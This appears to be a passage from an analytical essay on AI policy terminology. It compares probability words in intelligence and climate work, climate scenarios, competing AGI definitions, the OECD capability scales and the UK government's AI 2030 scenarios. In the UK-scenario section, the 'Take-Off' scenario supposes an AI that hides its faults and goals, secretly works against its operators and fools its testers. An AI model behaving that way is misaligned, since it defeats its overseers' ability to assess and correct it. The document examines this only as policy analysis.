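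Wallsten supports his count of four meanings with a handful of documents, not a survey, so it doesn't show how often the confusion does harm. He may also have missed a meaning. When the American government renamed its AI Safety Institute in June 2025, the commerce secretary referred to the institute's earlier mission as "censorship", which fits none of the four.

He also thinks that confusion over terms explains why AI summits achieve so little, but the Paris summit of February 2025 is a poor example of this. By his own account, Britain refused to sign the declaration because the text did too little about governance and security, and the United States refused because the text went too far towards regulation. The two governments seem to have understood the declaration well enough but wanted different things.

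Wallsten proposes building the missing vocabulary at an independent institute away from political capitals, with fourteen resident scholars and a budget of about $12 million a year. AI companies could endow it with $250 million that they could not withdraw. The institute should change its design or close if its research hasn't informed a single decision after five years.

In his view, the scholars wouldn't need access to AI models, just as the nuclear strategists didn't need enriched uranium. But the strategists did need to know roughly how destructive the weapons were and how fast they could arrive. One equivalent for AI is how much the technology speeds up its own development, and a few companies hold the best evidence about that. Without that evidence, scholars could define terms carefully and still not know which ones described the real situation.

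Wallsten raises several objections to his own argument. Rules for AI could entrench the largest companies, and controlling AI might require controlling computing in general. Governments might do better to adapt the institutions that oversee aviation or arms control, or to divide the work among several bodies. The most damaging objection is that the vocabulary may be missing because the problem it would describe is not well defined. Nuclear weapons were a single technology that few actors controlled, while AI has millions of users and many purposes, so order may emerge piecemeal, as it did on the internet.

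He answers that spending $12 million a year on an institute that proves unnecessary would be a small loss compared with needing such ideas in ten years and not having them. This is a fair argument for risking a small sum, but it would justify almost any small research institute.

### Words for probability

American intelligence officers had the much narrower problem of agreeing on what their words for probability meant, and it still took them decades. In March 1951 they warned that an attack on Yugoslavia by the Soviet Union's allies "should be considered a serious possibility". A few days later, a senior State Department official asked Sherman Kent, one of the officers responsible, what odds they meant. Kent recalls in *Words of Estimative Probability* that he gave his own estimate as about 65 to 35 in favour of an attack. This startled the official, who had taken the phrase to mean much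 lower odds.

Kent then asked the colleagues who had worked on the sentence and approved it with him what odds they had in mind. Their answers ranged from 20–80 to 80–20. They hadn't noticed that they disagreed about what the sentence meant.

Kent and a colleague, Max Foster, drew up a table to prevent this. They first listed eleven phrases and attached numbers to them. They then decided that their evidence couldn't support such fine distinctions, and started again from the numbers, with only five levels. "Probable" meant 75%, give or take about 12 points. They also wanted to ban adjectives in front of "possible", so that the word alone could mark events whose odds nobody could estimate. Colleagues whom Kent called "poets" resisted, and he gave up hope of an agreed vocabulary. He admitted the force of one of their arguments, that many readers are poets too and will miss the precision however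 hard a writer works at it.

Wark's *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions* describes a survey of 240 intelligence analysts. The results suggest that the problem lay in particular words, since some ordinary words work fairly well without a glossary while others are close to useless. When asked what "probably" meant, 90% of the analysts gave an answer within 10 percentage points of 75%. For "serious possibility", only 49% came within 10 points of the most common answer, and the significant range of replies ran from 25% to 95%.

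American intelligence agencies were slow to standardize how they expressed uncertainty. Kesselman (2008) found no consistent wording across 58 years of American estimates. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried printing percentages in two of its main publications, according to the CIA. A flawed 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons used terms of confidence without explaining them. According to the National Intelligence University, that estimate and the attacks of 11 September 2001 helped bring about a 2004 law on how analysts express uncertainty, which led to common standards in 2007.

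The current version, *Analytic Standards* (2015) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), divides probability into seven bands with fixed names. It also requires analysts to state any assumption an argument depends on and to explain what follows if that assumption is wrong, which makes part of the key assumptions check compulsory.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, has its own seven terms for likelihood. *Improving Communication of Uncertainty* (Budescu, Broomell and Por, 2009) lists them with their meanings. The three scales share much of their wording but often give different names to the same chance. The table uses the strongest term that fits each chance.

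| Chance | Kent | ODNI | IPCC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | Almost certain | Very likely | Very likely |
| 85% | Probable | Very likely | Likely |
| 58% | Chances about even | Likely | About as likely as not |
| 38% | Probably not | Unlikely | About as likely as not |
| 15% | No term | Very unlikely | Unlikely |

Anyone who writes that an AI system is "likely" to do something should therefore name the scale or, better, give the number.

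Budescu and colleagues tested how 223 volunteers understood the IPCC's terms for probability in 13 sentences based on its 2007 report. The IPCC uses "very likely" for chances above 90%, but a quarter of the volunteers took it to mean less than 70%. One-click access to the official table hardly helped. Among volunteers who had it, 19% of the ranges they gave fitted the scale completely, compared with 13% among those who didn't. Printing the numbers beside the word in the sentence helped more, cutting the share of best guesses outside the official range from 53% to 41%.

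The gap was widest for "very unlikely", which the IPCC uses for chances below 10%. The median reader took it to mean 33% when the sentence didn't include numbers, and 17% when it did. The test may exaggerate this problem, because the researchers had reversed four of the sentences to balance the design. In one, readers had to interpret a statement that heat waves were "very unlikely" not to become more frequent.

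In a later study, more than 11,000 people in 24 countries made the same kind of mistake, and the vast majority read "very likely" as around 70%. Fordham University reports that adding numbers doubled how often people read the most extreme terms correctly. Budescu (2016) advised the IPCC to let its authors narrow a range when the evidence allows, for example by writing "likely (65%–75%)".

Using numbers to express probability removes only part of a sentence's ambiguity. Budescu and colleagues point out in their 2009 paper that two people can agree on what "very unlikely" means and still disagree about what counts as a "large abrupt transition" in Atlantic circulation. Forecasters of AI risk had the same problem when they agreed on a question but pictured different events.

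### Common scenarios for the climate

Climate researchers needed common scenarios as well as common words, because simulating the climate of 2100 requires assumptions about emissions. From the early 2010s they used Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs). These describe how greenhouse gases and other influences on the climate might change, but don't specify the social causes. The number in a pathway's name is its radiative forcing in 2100, the extra energy the atmosphere traps, in watts per square metre.

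The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) describe social conditions in five scenarios: sustainability, a middle road, regional rivalry, inequality and fossil-fuelled development. Each has its own assumptions about population, economic growth, technology and international cooperation. Researchers add climate policy separately, so "SSP2-4.5" means a middle-road society with enough policy to hold radiative forcing to 4.5 watts per square metre.

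The five societies and the levels of forcing form a grid, with societies down the side and forcing along the top. Researchers can compare cells along a row to estimate what stronger climate policy would cost a given society, or down a column to estimate how much more harm roughly the same warming does in a divided world than in a cooperative one. A scenario told as a single story doesn't allow either comparison, because its society and its policies change together.

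Running a full climate model takes a lot of computing time, so a group of researchers chooses a few scenarios for all the modelling teams to use. *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)* (Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) describes the process. In the previous round, most teams ran the main scenarios. Because they started from the same human influences, differences between their results came from the models and natural variability rather than from different guesses about society. The spread therefore shows how uncertain the science is. Researchers who study harvests or floods could use the same runs, and the results contributed to the work of all three IPCC working groups, which cover physical science, impacts and ways to cut emissions.

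AI forecasts lack this advantage, since two forecasts whose dates differ by five years may also differ in a dozen premises. Some writers have started to borrow from the climate researchers, and the Centre for Future Generations' *Advanced AI Possible Futures* lists the SSPs among the scenarios it is modelled on.

Sharing scenarios also has drawbacks. The last set took five years, from the first data in 2015 to the final climate runs in 2020, and by then several of its "future" years had passed. A field that moves as fast as AI couldn't wait that long. The scenarios also leave out any effect of climate change on the societies they describe, because the researchers who study those effects use the scenarios as their starting point. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the omission matters most when warming is high. But anyone who takes only the economic figures from a high-warming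 scenario still gets an economy that grows as if the warming did no damage.

### How a worst case became "business as usual"

RCP8.5 had the highest emissions of the older pathways. It assumed coal burning would increase 500% by 2100, according to Inside Climate News' *Worst Case Climate Scenario Might Be (Slightly) Less Dire Than Thought*. The Pacific Climate Impacts Consortium (2021) notes that RCP8.5's developers meant it as a high-emissions scenario, but that scientific and popular writers widely called it "business as usual".

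The label probably spread because researchers judged climate policies against an imagined world that had none. "No climate policy" and "business as usual" sound alike, but the second phrase also implies that the world is heading there. A researcher who picked up the phrase along with the data could present the damage from a worst case as the damage to expect, even if every calculation was correct. Using a common pathway made the studies comparable, but it also hid the problem, because comparing studies that share a premise can't reveal that the premise is wrong.

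In *Emissions*, published in January 2020, Hausfather and Peters (2020) asked people to stop treating the worst case as the most likely outcome. The climate scientist Michael Mann (2020) replied the same day in *The STORY about the ‘business as usual’ story is misleading*, complaining that a newspaper article dismissing the need for rapid cuts in emissions had relied on an earlier version of Hausfather's argument. In *BAU wow wow*, another climate scientist, Gavin Schmidt (2020), was happy to drop the phrase "business as usual" but thought that merely doing so was "not very substantive".

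Later figures suggest that the choice of baseline matters. Hausfather (2026), in *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios*, compares RCP8.5's successor, SSP5-8.5, with the world's path under current policies. The two differ by about 1.7°C of warming by 2100, and he attributes about 0.7°C of that to genuine progress. The rest exists because the old baseline was never particularly likely. Anyone who took that baseline for "business as usual" would therefore credit the world with more than twice the progress it has made.

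The newest set, which researchers will use for the next IPCC assessment, has seven scenarios. The highest leads to about 3.3°C of warming by 2100, compared with 4.7°C for SSP5-8.5, with half as much carbon dioxide emitted by then. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call emissions as high as those in SSP5-8.5 implausible because of cheaper renewable energy, new climate policies and recent emissions. The new set has no baseline without climate policy, but its "Medium" scenario keeps the policies in force in 2025 unchanged and reaches 2.9°C.

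These changes make the scenarios more realistic but harder to compare with earlier ones. The old high scenario described a society growing rich on fossil fuels, while the new one describes a world of rival regions. If a new study estimates different damage from high emissions than an older study did, part of the difference may come from the different society each scenario assumes.

The American president responded to the retirement of RCP8.5 with the word "WRONG!", according to Skeptical Science's *On the death of RCP8.5*. The charge makes sense only if the pathway was a forecast. Its developers had never offered it as one, but years of calling it "business as usual" had made it sound like one.

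The same thing could happen again, because Van Vuuren and colleagues give their scenarios no probabilities. They call every scenario "plausible", which they define as having a "non-negligible likelihood", and one reader could take that to mean 1% and another 20%. They have a good reason for leaving out probabilities, since any numbers would depend on subjective judgements that researchers don't share. Kent reserved the word "possible", with no odds attached, for such cases. But readers who get no odds tend to supply their own, and many readers of RCP8.5 thought it far too likely.

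The new names may make this worse. "SSP2-4.5" was obscure, but readers could tell from it which society and how much forcing a study had assumed. "Medium" sounds like the expected outcome, and Van Vuuren and colleagues already warn against treating it as the "most likely" scenario. "Policies frozen at 2025" would have been clumsier, but anyone using it would have repeated the assumption.

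## The word AGI and the OECD's capability scale

Readers of AI forecasts have long supplied their own meaning for the term AGI (artificial general intelligence). Most people use it to mean AI roughly as capable as a person, but they disagree about which person to compare it with, on which tasks, and how to test this.

### Five definitions

OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This definition is based on the labour market, but the charter doesn't specify whether "most" is measured by tasks, jobs or wages. If it's measured by wages, an AI that does all desk work better than people but can't do anything physical would be AGI in a country where desk work earns 55% of all wages, but not in one where it earns 35%.

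In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind replaced the single threshold for AGI with a series of levels. They placed ChatGPT at the lowest, "emerging" AGI, which requires a system only to match or slightly beat an unskilled person across a wide range of non-physical tasks. The next level, "competent" AGI, requires a system to do at least as well as the median skilled adult, and is the closest to what most people mean by AGI. The researchers didn't specify a list of tasks, so two laboratories could assign the same model to different levels.

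In October 2025, Dan Hendrycks, who runs the Center for AI Safety, and his colleagues defined AGI as AI that matches the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They listed ten abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence, weighted each at 10%, and scored GPT-4 at 27% and GPT-5 at 57%. Both models got zero for storing long-term memories. The total can mislead, because a model could score 90% and still be unable to remember a customer from one day to the next.

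Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think it is a mistake to define the AGI threshold by the model alone, because what an AI can accomplish also depends on its surroundings, including the records it can read and what the law lets it do. A model might replace a clerk in an office with digital files but be useless in one with paper files.

The last definition comes from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), which advises the governments of mostly rich countries. The OECD scores AI from 1 to 5 on nine abilities, with 5 meaning human level. *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, an OECD working paper by Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), describes a version of AGI that scores 5 on all nine. Two of the nine are physical, so an AI that reached human level only in the other seven would not qualify.

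| Definition | What it assumes | Do late-2026 models meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Paid work is a good measure of intelligence | Not on present evidence. None of the six models that Hong tested met Epoch AI's standard for its staff |
| DeepMind's "competent" AGI | People can agree on which tasks to count | Nobody can settle this without a list of tasks. The case is strong for mathematics and weaker for learning new skills |
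| Hendrycks and colleagues | A theory of how human abilities fit together also suits machines | Only new scores on all ten abilities could settle it. Long-term memory is the one to watch |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Surroundings matter as much as the model | No test of a model alone can settle it, and the answer differs between workplaces |
| OECD | General intelligence includes bodily skill | No. Models still fail simple visual tasks, which rules out a 5 for vision |

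Definitions also change as people repeat them. Hobbs and colleagues cite OpenAI for defining AGI as systems that "match or exceed" human abilities at most valuable work. OpenAI's charter requires the systems to outperform people and to be highly autonomous. A system that equalled people but needed constant supervision would therefore meet the paraphrased definition but not the original.

These different definitions make forecasts of "AGI by" some year hard to compare. Suppose a forecaster expects AI to outperform people at most paid work by 2030, to do all knowledge work by 2034, and to match human manual dexterity by 2046. She could truthfully predict AGI by 2030 if she followed OpenAI's charter, by 2034 if she followed *AI 2040*, or by 2046 if she followed the OECD. Two forecasters may therefore give dates 16 years apart while expecting the same developments, or give the same date while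 expecting very different ones.

### A contract that turned on the word

For a time, the definition of AGI also had commercial consequences for Microsoft and OpenAI. Microsoft is a major shareholder in OpenAI, holds a licence to its technology and receives a share of its revenue. Willison (2026) has collected the successive wordings of their agreement. Under the terms of October 2025, OpenAI could declare that it had reached AGI, and an independent panel of experts would verify the claim. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end when the panel confirmed the claim or at the end of 2030, whichever came first.

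OpenAI's payments to Microsoft also depended on AGI, so each company stood to gain from a different definition. If the payments were $5 billion a year and two reasonable definitions gave dates four years apart, the panel's choice of definition would have determined which company got $20 billion. The evidence could not have helped the experts choose, because the question was about what a word means.

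In February 2026 OpenAI and Microsoft announced that their contractual definition of AGI hadn't changed, but two months later they agreed new terms. According to OpenAI's *Next phase of Microsoft partnership*, Microsoft's licence now runs through 2032, and OpenAI will pay Microsoft through 2030, up to a total cap, "independent of OpenAI’s technology progress". Directions on Microsoft (2026), an analyst firm, interprets that phrase as the end of the AGI clause.

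Both companies had lawyers, money at stake and years of experience with the word AGI, and they still replaced its definition with dates. The new terms don't prove that they did so because the definition was unworkable, since the terms were part of a wider bargain in which Microsoft's licence stopped being exclusive.

OpenAI's charter also promises that if a safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start helping. The charter gives a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. It names no outside judge, so OpenAI can decide whether a rival is close to AGI, and could postpone the promise indefinitely by reading "most economically valuable work" strictly enough.

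Legislators can more easily set a threshold that doesn't depend on defining AGI. California's vetoed SB 1047 would have covered models that took more than a set amount of computing power and money to train. Those quantities are poor measures of danger, but a company can tell in advance whether its model will exceed them.

### Whether to drop the term

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AGI isn't a milestone. They expect no sudden change in the economy when a model crosses some threshold, because firms will still have to reorganise around it. A government would also have no particular action to take if someone announced that AGI had arrived. Toner likewise left the date of AGI out of her three debates.

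Someone who expects an intelligence explosion will reject the first of these points, because they think one threshold, the automation of AI research, matters enormously. But they don't need the word AGI either. "AI that can do a leading company's research without people" describes the threshold more exactly, and such a system needn't be AGI by the OECD's definition.

There are two better reasons to keep the term. First, AI companies raise money and choose projects with AGI as their stated aim, so officials who refuse to discuss it will misunderstand what the companies are trying to do. Second, without the word it is hard to express the claim that a single system could take over nearly any job and learn the next one. The AI 2027 team and their critics defined "strong AGI" in a joint essay, which helped them see how far they agreed.

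The word AGI is useful in an argument when the writer defines it. Contracts and laws need terms that two hostile parties would read the same way, and AGI has never been one.

### Nine scores in place of one word

The OECD spent five years developing its alternative. According to the OECD, 32 experts wrote the chapters of the technical report behind the scales and another 25 reviewed them. Level 1 covers things that AI mastered long ago, and a system at level 5 can replicate every aspect of the human ability. The OECD places a system at a level only if it shows most of what that level describes "consistently and reliably", so one successful demonstration isn't enough.

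Each scale combines several narrower skills. The vision scale, for example, covers how varied the objects are, how much the background changes, how well the system learns and how many kinds of visual tasks it can do. Metacognition means checking one's own reasoning and knowing how confident to be.

Hobbs and colleagues use the scales to describe four trajectories to 2030. If progress stalls, as airliner speeds did after 1960, AI in 2030 closely resembles AI in 2025. If it slows, AI becomes a useful assistant for well-defined tasks that take a person hours or days. If it continues, AI handles many month-long professional tasks on a computer with only general directions. If it accelerates, AI matches people in most or all mental abilities. Each trajectory has two variants in which some abilities are ahead of or behind the rest.

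The table gives the scores for late 2024, which also apply if progress stalls, and then the scores for the other trajectories and for two variants of "continues".

| Ability | Late 2024 | Slows | Continues | Forgetful AI | Digital-only AI | Accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Social interaction | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Problem solving | 2 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
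| Creativity | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Metacognition and critical thinking | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Knowledge, learning and memory | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Vision | 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| Physical manipulation | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |
| Robotic intelligence | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | 4 |

Forgetful AI starts from the "continues" scores and loses a point for memory, because developers never find a good way for a system to keep learning after its release. It also loses a point for social interaction, because a system that can't remember people deals with them less well, and one for problem solving, because hard problems often depend on something learned earlier. Its scores for vision and manipulation stay the same.

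Digital-only AI loses its three points on vision and the two physical abilities. It can learn a job over several months and keep track of everyone involved, but it can't work reliably in a kitchen.

Both variants score 30 points in total, compared with 33 for "continues", but they lose points on different abilities and would affect different workers. Suppose an account manager's job needs a 3 for social interaction and a 4 each for problem solving and memory, while a warehouse picker's needs a 4 for vision and a 3 for each physical ability. Forgetful AI meets all the picker's requirements but falls a point short on each of the manager's, while digital-only AI meets the manager's but falls short on the picker's. A labour ministry that knew only the totals, or only that neither system was AGI, could not tell which workers to retrain.

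The OECD has since used this kind of comparison to measure how exposed each occupation is to AI. It compares the nine scores with what each occupation requires and calculates a gap. A smaller gap means more exposure. Anyone building such an index has to decide how to weigh one missing point against another. Adding them up, as in the totals above, assumes that the step from 2 to 3 is as large as the step from 3 to 4, and that each step is the same size on every scale, but the definitions of the levels don't guarantee either.

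### How the trajectories have aged

The four trajectories were partly out of date when the OECD published them. Hobbs and colleagues used evidence up to October 2025, but they measured change "from 2025" against ratings that the OECD (2025) had finalised in November 2024. If AI improved on any scale between those dates, the scores for stalled progress are too low.

The OECD gave the trajectories no probabilities because it considered the future too uncertain, and it concluded that the evidence couldn't rule out any of them. Climate researchers made the same choice and left readers to guess how likely a "plausible" scenario was. Later in the paper, the OECD reports that the experts it consulted mostly expected AI in 2030 to resemble the "slows" or "continues" trajectory, although all of them thought a wide range of outcomes plausible. An official who read only the four summaries would miss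 this, and the trajectories would seem equally likely.

Each trajectory also comes with time horizons, which are easier to check than scores. Hobbs and colleagues started from METR's measurements and a doubling time of seven months for software tasks. They kept the seven months for "continues", made each doubling take 30% longer than the one before for "slows", and made each take 10% less time for "accelerates", as in the AI 2027 timeline model. They call the 10% "relatively arbitrary". They calculate that shortening each doubling by 30% instead would bring the accelerated future forward to 2027, and shortening it by 3% would delay it to 2034.

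The "continues" trajectory reaches software tasks of 24 days by mid-2030. These are 24-hour days, because the paper counts a month as 43,830 minutes, or 730 hours. The tasks would therefore take 576 hours, which is nearly three and a half months of full-time work rather than the roughly five weeks that 24 working days would take. The same appendix gives GPT-5's horizon as 217 minutes in the text, but a table gives the longest observed horizon as 137 minutes. The table is correct, since METR's estimate for GPT-5 was 2 hours 17 minutes, and somebody probably misread "2:17" as 217 minutes.

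Starting from 137 minutes in August 2025, when OpenAI released GPT-5, the three growing trajectories give these horizons for November 2026:

| Trajectory | Horizon in November 2026 | Horizon in mid-2030, according to the paper |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | under 5 hours | 4 hours |
| Slows | about 8.5 hours | 2 days |
| Continues | about 10 hours | 24 days |
| Accelerates | about 11 hours | over 1 month |

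METR measured up to 27 hours, well above even the accelerating path. The new tasks are harder and may not be comparable with the old ones, but dividing the figure by the factor of 2.3 considered earlier would still leave about 12 hours. At METR's current pace of one doubling every 3.6 months, public models would reach the "slows" level for mid-2030 early in 2027, and the "continues" level in early 2028. This is partly because "continues" assumes a doubling every seven months, which was already slower than the pace of 2025. Greenblatt put that year's doubling time at about 135 days, or four and a half months.

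The written descriptions support the same conclusion for mathematics. If progress had stalled, AI could do some university mathematics but would struggle with new problems, and if it had slowed, AI would reason like a researcher by 2030. OpenAI's agents solved a Millennium problem seven months after the paper came out. This rules out a plateau at the 2025 level, though progress could still stall at the 2026 level.

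METR's tasks and mathematics are where AI was always likely to do best, so results there don't show that AI is on the accelerating trajectory. The "continues" trajectory also requires high reliability, and the evidence on that is less favorable.

### The floor under the scores

In *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy. For one question, the model has to look at a picture of coffee mugs and count those in front that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants, so a model that gets one right by luck may still get others wrong, which would show that it hasn't mastered the task.

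The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, and 100% when one success in several tries was enough. When they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and all the variants, their average fell to 85.8%, so they evidently have the abilities in question but use them unevenly. *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions* (Faisal, 2026) attributes the best of these results, 92.4%, to OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Among twelve representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, the lowest result was 18.6%.

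These figures overstate how often AI fails at easy tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues were looking for failures. An original question qualified for the exam only if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries and reviewers found the failure absurd. The exam does show that the newest models still fail some easy questions. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with pictures than with text.

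This makes it doubtful that vision has reached the 4 that "continues" expects on the OECD's scales and, together with the results in mathematics, suggests that digital-only AI is the closest of the paper's variants to the models of late 2026. But neither METR's tasks nor Google's questions involve robots, so they can't show whether the two physical scores have moved. There are also signs of forgetful AI, such as the agent that lost track of its credentials while publishing an iPhone app. Proper scores would require experts to apply the OECD's descriptions to current systems.

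The exam also reveals a weakness in the scale. A level requires a system to show "most aspects" of an ability reliably, but the scale doesn't set an error rate. Two systems could both earn a 4 for vision even if one misreads 3 forms in 100 and the other 1 in 1,000. An office that processes 1,000 forms a day would have 30 mistakes to find with the first system and one with the second. A person might need to check every form the first system reads, which could cancel the saving from automation. Publishing an error rate next to each level would fix this.

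### What nine scores leave out

The scales compare an AI with one person, so they miss the effect of running many copies. About 10,000 agents worked on the Navier–Stokes problem for 88 hours. All nine scores would be the same if there had been ten agents, or if the work had taken a year. A government worried about unemployment or cyberattacks needs to know how many AIs can run, how fast they work and what they cost, as well as what they can do. Most definitions of AGI also leave these out, although the joint essay's definition of "strong AGI" did require AI to be faster and cheaper than people.

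The OECD's nine ratings also may not describe a single machine. They cover language models, robots, social agents and older rule-based programs, each at the cutting edge of its own field. The 3 for language and the 2 for physical manipulation in late 2024 could belong to different systems in different laboratories. Combining these abilities in one system is a large part of the problem AI companies are trying to solve.

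Only the word "general" in AGI makes it fairly clear that the term refers to a single system with many abilities. If a law took effect once AI had scored 4 on all nine scales, nine specialist programs could trigger it, even if none could do another's job. To prevent this, the drafters would have to specify that one system must earn all nine scores.

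## The UK government's five AI scenarios as a common baseline

The OECD's trajectories describe what AI might be able to do in 2030, but a ministry also needs to know who will control the technology, how much firms will use it and what will happen to jobs. In 2023 the Government Office for Science, which advises British ministers, tried to cover all of this in five short scenarios. It developed them quickly, with help from more than 70 experts, so they would be ready for the AI safety summit Britain hosted that November. The government published them in April 2025 and a revised set in June 2026.

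### From 32 futures to five

The Government Office for Science developed its *AI 2030 Scenarios* (2025) using morphological analysis, which means listing every combination of outcomes on several axes and removing those that contradict themselves. The team collected 27 uncertainties about AI and grouped them into five "critical uncertainties", which it judged both very important and very uncertain: capability, access, safety, level of use and geopolitics. For each one, the team wrote two extreme outcomes for 2030. Access, for instance, could be "controlled", with large companies running most systems, or "open", with start-ups and open-source developers running many of their own.

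Two outcomes on each of five axes give 2⁵ = 32 combinations. The team tested each outcome against every outcome on the other axes. There are ten pairs of axes and four pairs of outcomes for each, so the team had 40 pairs to judge. Striking out a pair rules out the 2³ = 8 combinations that contain it, because the other three axes can still take either value. As few as four strikes can therefore reduce the 32 combinations to 13, the number the team had left. Experts then voted to help choose a final five that were diverse and interesting.

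The office doesn't say which 19 combinations it removed, but it does say which outcomes the experts thought belonged together. The experts linked unsafe AI with low use, because people and businesses are unlikely to trust systems that worry them. If, for example, the team had made this a rule and removed every combination that paired "less safe" with "higher use", eight combinations would have gone. One of them is a world in which highly capable AI is unsafe, widely used and controlled by a few companies, and countries cooperate little.

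That is almost exactly "Take-Off", the most dangerous scenario in the 2026 set. In Take-Off, people rely on an unsafe system because it hides its faults and because countries are racing each other. So the two outcomes contradict each other only if people can see the danger and are free to wait. None of the five scenarios from 2023 combined low safety with high use, and someone who read only those five could not have known whether the team had rejected the combination or why.

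The team was willing to depart from the experts' views. The experts expected highly capable AI to go with controlled access, since it would probably need enormous amounts of data and computing power. Yet in "Unpredictable Advanced AI", open-source developers have highly capable AI. To make this believable, the writers added a breakthrough in which those developers combine small, cheap systems into powerful agents. The method is most useful when two features of a scenario seem to conflict like this, because the writers can then see which premise their story has to supply.

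The office also left out any largely favourable future. It wanted departments to test policies against problems, and most of its experts thought a good outcome would need government action. Researchers showed the scenarios to 32 members of the public, who preferred "AI Disappoints", in which progress is slow. One said that in this future "society is still here, and jobs are still here". Their preference is weak evidence that people want slow progress, because every alternative was unpleasant by design.

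### What changed in 2026

The Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) scores six critical uncertainties from 1 to 5. A high score for access means many people can get the best AI, and a high score for displacement means AI replaces many workers.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Displacement | Cooperation | The world in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
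| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 | Progress has slowed, and firms rarely let AI act alone |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 | Progress has slowed, but open models are strong and cyberattacks are common |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 | AI can do most remote work, people still oversee it, and the economy booms |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 | AI has the same abilities, two American companies dominate, and unemployment is at recession levels |
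| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | AI outperforms experts, hides its goals and controls critical systems |

The sixth uncertainty came from splitting a 2023 axis that covered both how much people used AI and how it affected their jobs. "AI Disrupts the Workforce" scored 3 on that axis and "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" scored 5, although the first had rising unemployment and the second had few net job losses. As a measure of disruption at work, the scores put the two scenarios in the wrong order. Combining use and job effects on one axis meant assuming that the second follows from the first.

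Reviewers objected to this assumption, and the new axes make it easy to dispute. Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy have the same capability and nearly the same adoption, but displacement is 2 in one and 4 in the other. The difference comes from other assumptions about law, custom, the supply of computing power, and whether firms use AI to produce more or to employ fewer people. A labour ministry can now examine these assumptions directly.

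In 2023 the office treated superintelligence as a "wildcard", possible but unlikely by 2030, and left it out of the five scenarios. In 2026 it made rapid self-improvement part of Take-Off. It also added Augmented Growth, a mostly good future, to give a more balanced picture.

The 2023 and 2026 scores aren't comparable. In 2023 the lowest capability score meant AI that answered when called on and needed human oversight, but in 2026 it means AI that writes nearly all code. The office lowered the capability score from 3 to 1 when it turned "AI 'Wild West'" into Open Frontier, even though the AI in the new version can do far more. It also moved criminal misuse from the "use" axis to "security", without listing this among its changes.

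The largest change is in the safety score, which the office lowered from 4 to 1 when it turned "Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge" into Take-Off. In the old scenario, a very powerful system had passed all the agreed checks, though some experts doubted that the checks were good enough. In the new one, the system is secretly working against its operators. The office seems to have switched from scoring how safe the system looks to scoring how safe it is, so a model that fooled its testers could get a 4 under the old standard and a 1 under the new one.

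### Premises the office admits, and some it doesn't

The office says its scenarios generally assume that more capable AI will lead to more adoption, and that this could be wrong if access is limited or if laws and habits get in the way. As a result, no scenario combines high capability with low adoption. The 2023 set had one, Unpredictable Advanced AI, which scored 5 for capability and 2 for use, but the office merged it into Take-Off.

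The missing scenario is close to the future that Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect, in which AI keeps improving but institutions slow its spread. It also resembles the present. According to the office's figures for 2026, only about one in four British firms uses AI, and fewer than a third of the employees in those firms use it. A department counting on AI to raise productivity should consider what happens if use stays this low while the technology improves, but it would have to write that scenario itself.

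The second stated premise is that the British government does nothing new. This suits scenarios meant for testing policies, because a scenario that already contained a policy would be useless for testing it. But the office doesn't keep to this premise in Augmented Growth, where the Five Eyes countries, an intelligence alliance that includes Britain, agree on safety standards with other allies. AI also transforms public services, which could hardly happen in Britain without government decisions. The scenario with the best outcome therefore already includes new British policy, and an official who used it to test a proposal for international standards would be assuming the proposal's success.

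An annex lists other conditions that must hold in the scenarios with high adoption and displacement: the world's stock of computing power keeps growing exponentially, AI becomes much cheaper than an employee doing the same work, neither regulation nor a public backlash stops firms from using it, and Britain keeps its access to foreign models. Transformation Economy depends on the last condition. If the United States cut Britain off, AI would displace fewer British workers, but the government would face a different crisis as firms lost tools they depended on. The list is one of the most useful parts of the report, but it applies to several scenarios at once and appears far from their descriptions.

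The office gives no probabilities, but some of its findings imply that some scenarios are more likely than others. For example, it expects a few companies to go on dominating the most advanced AI until 2030. That makes Open Frontier, where many companies and countries compete at that level, less likely than the other scenarios, though the office doesn't say by how much. Readers may also infer probabilities from the number of scenarios. Progress slows in two of the five, continues in two and takes off in one, so readers could easily assume the chances are 40%, 40% and 20%.

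The office also concludes that AI capabilities will continue to increase. But it had defined the lowest capability score as AI substantially more capable than today's, so every scenario had to include an increase. The conclusion may well be right, but its support has to come from evidence about AI, not from its appearance in all five scenarios.

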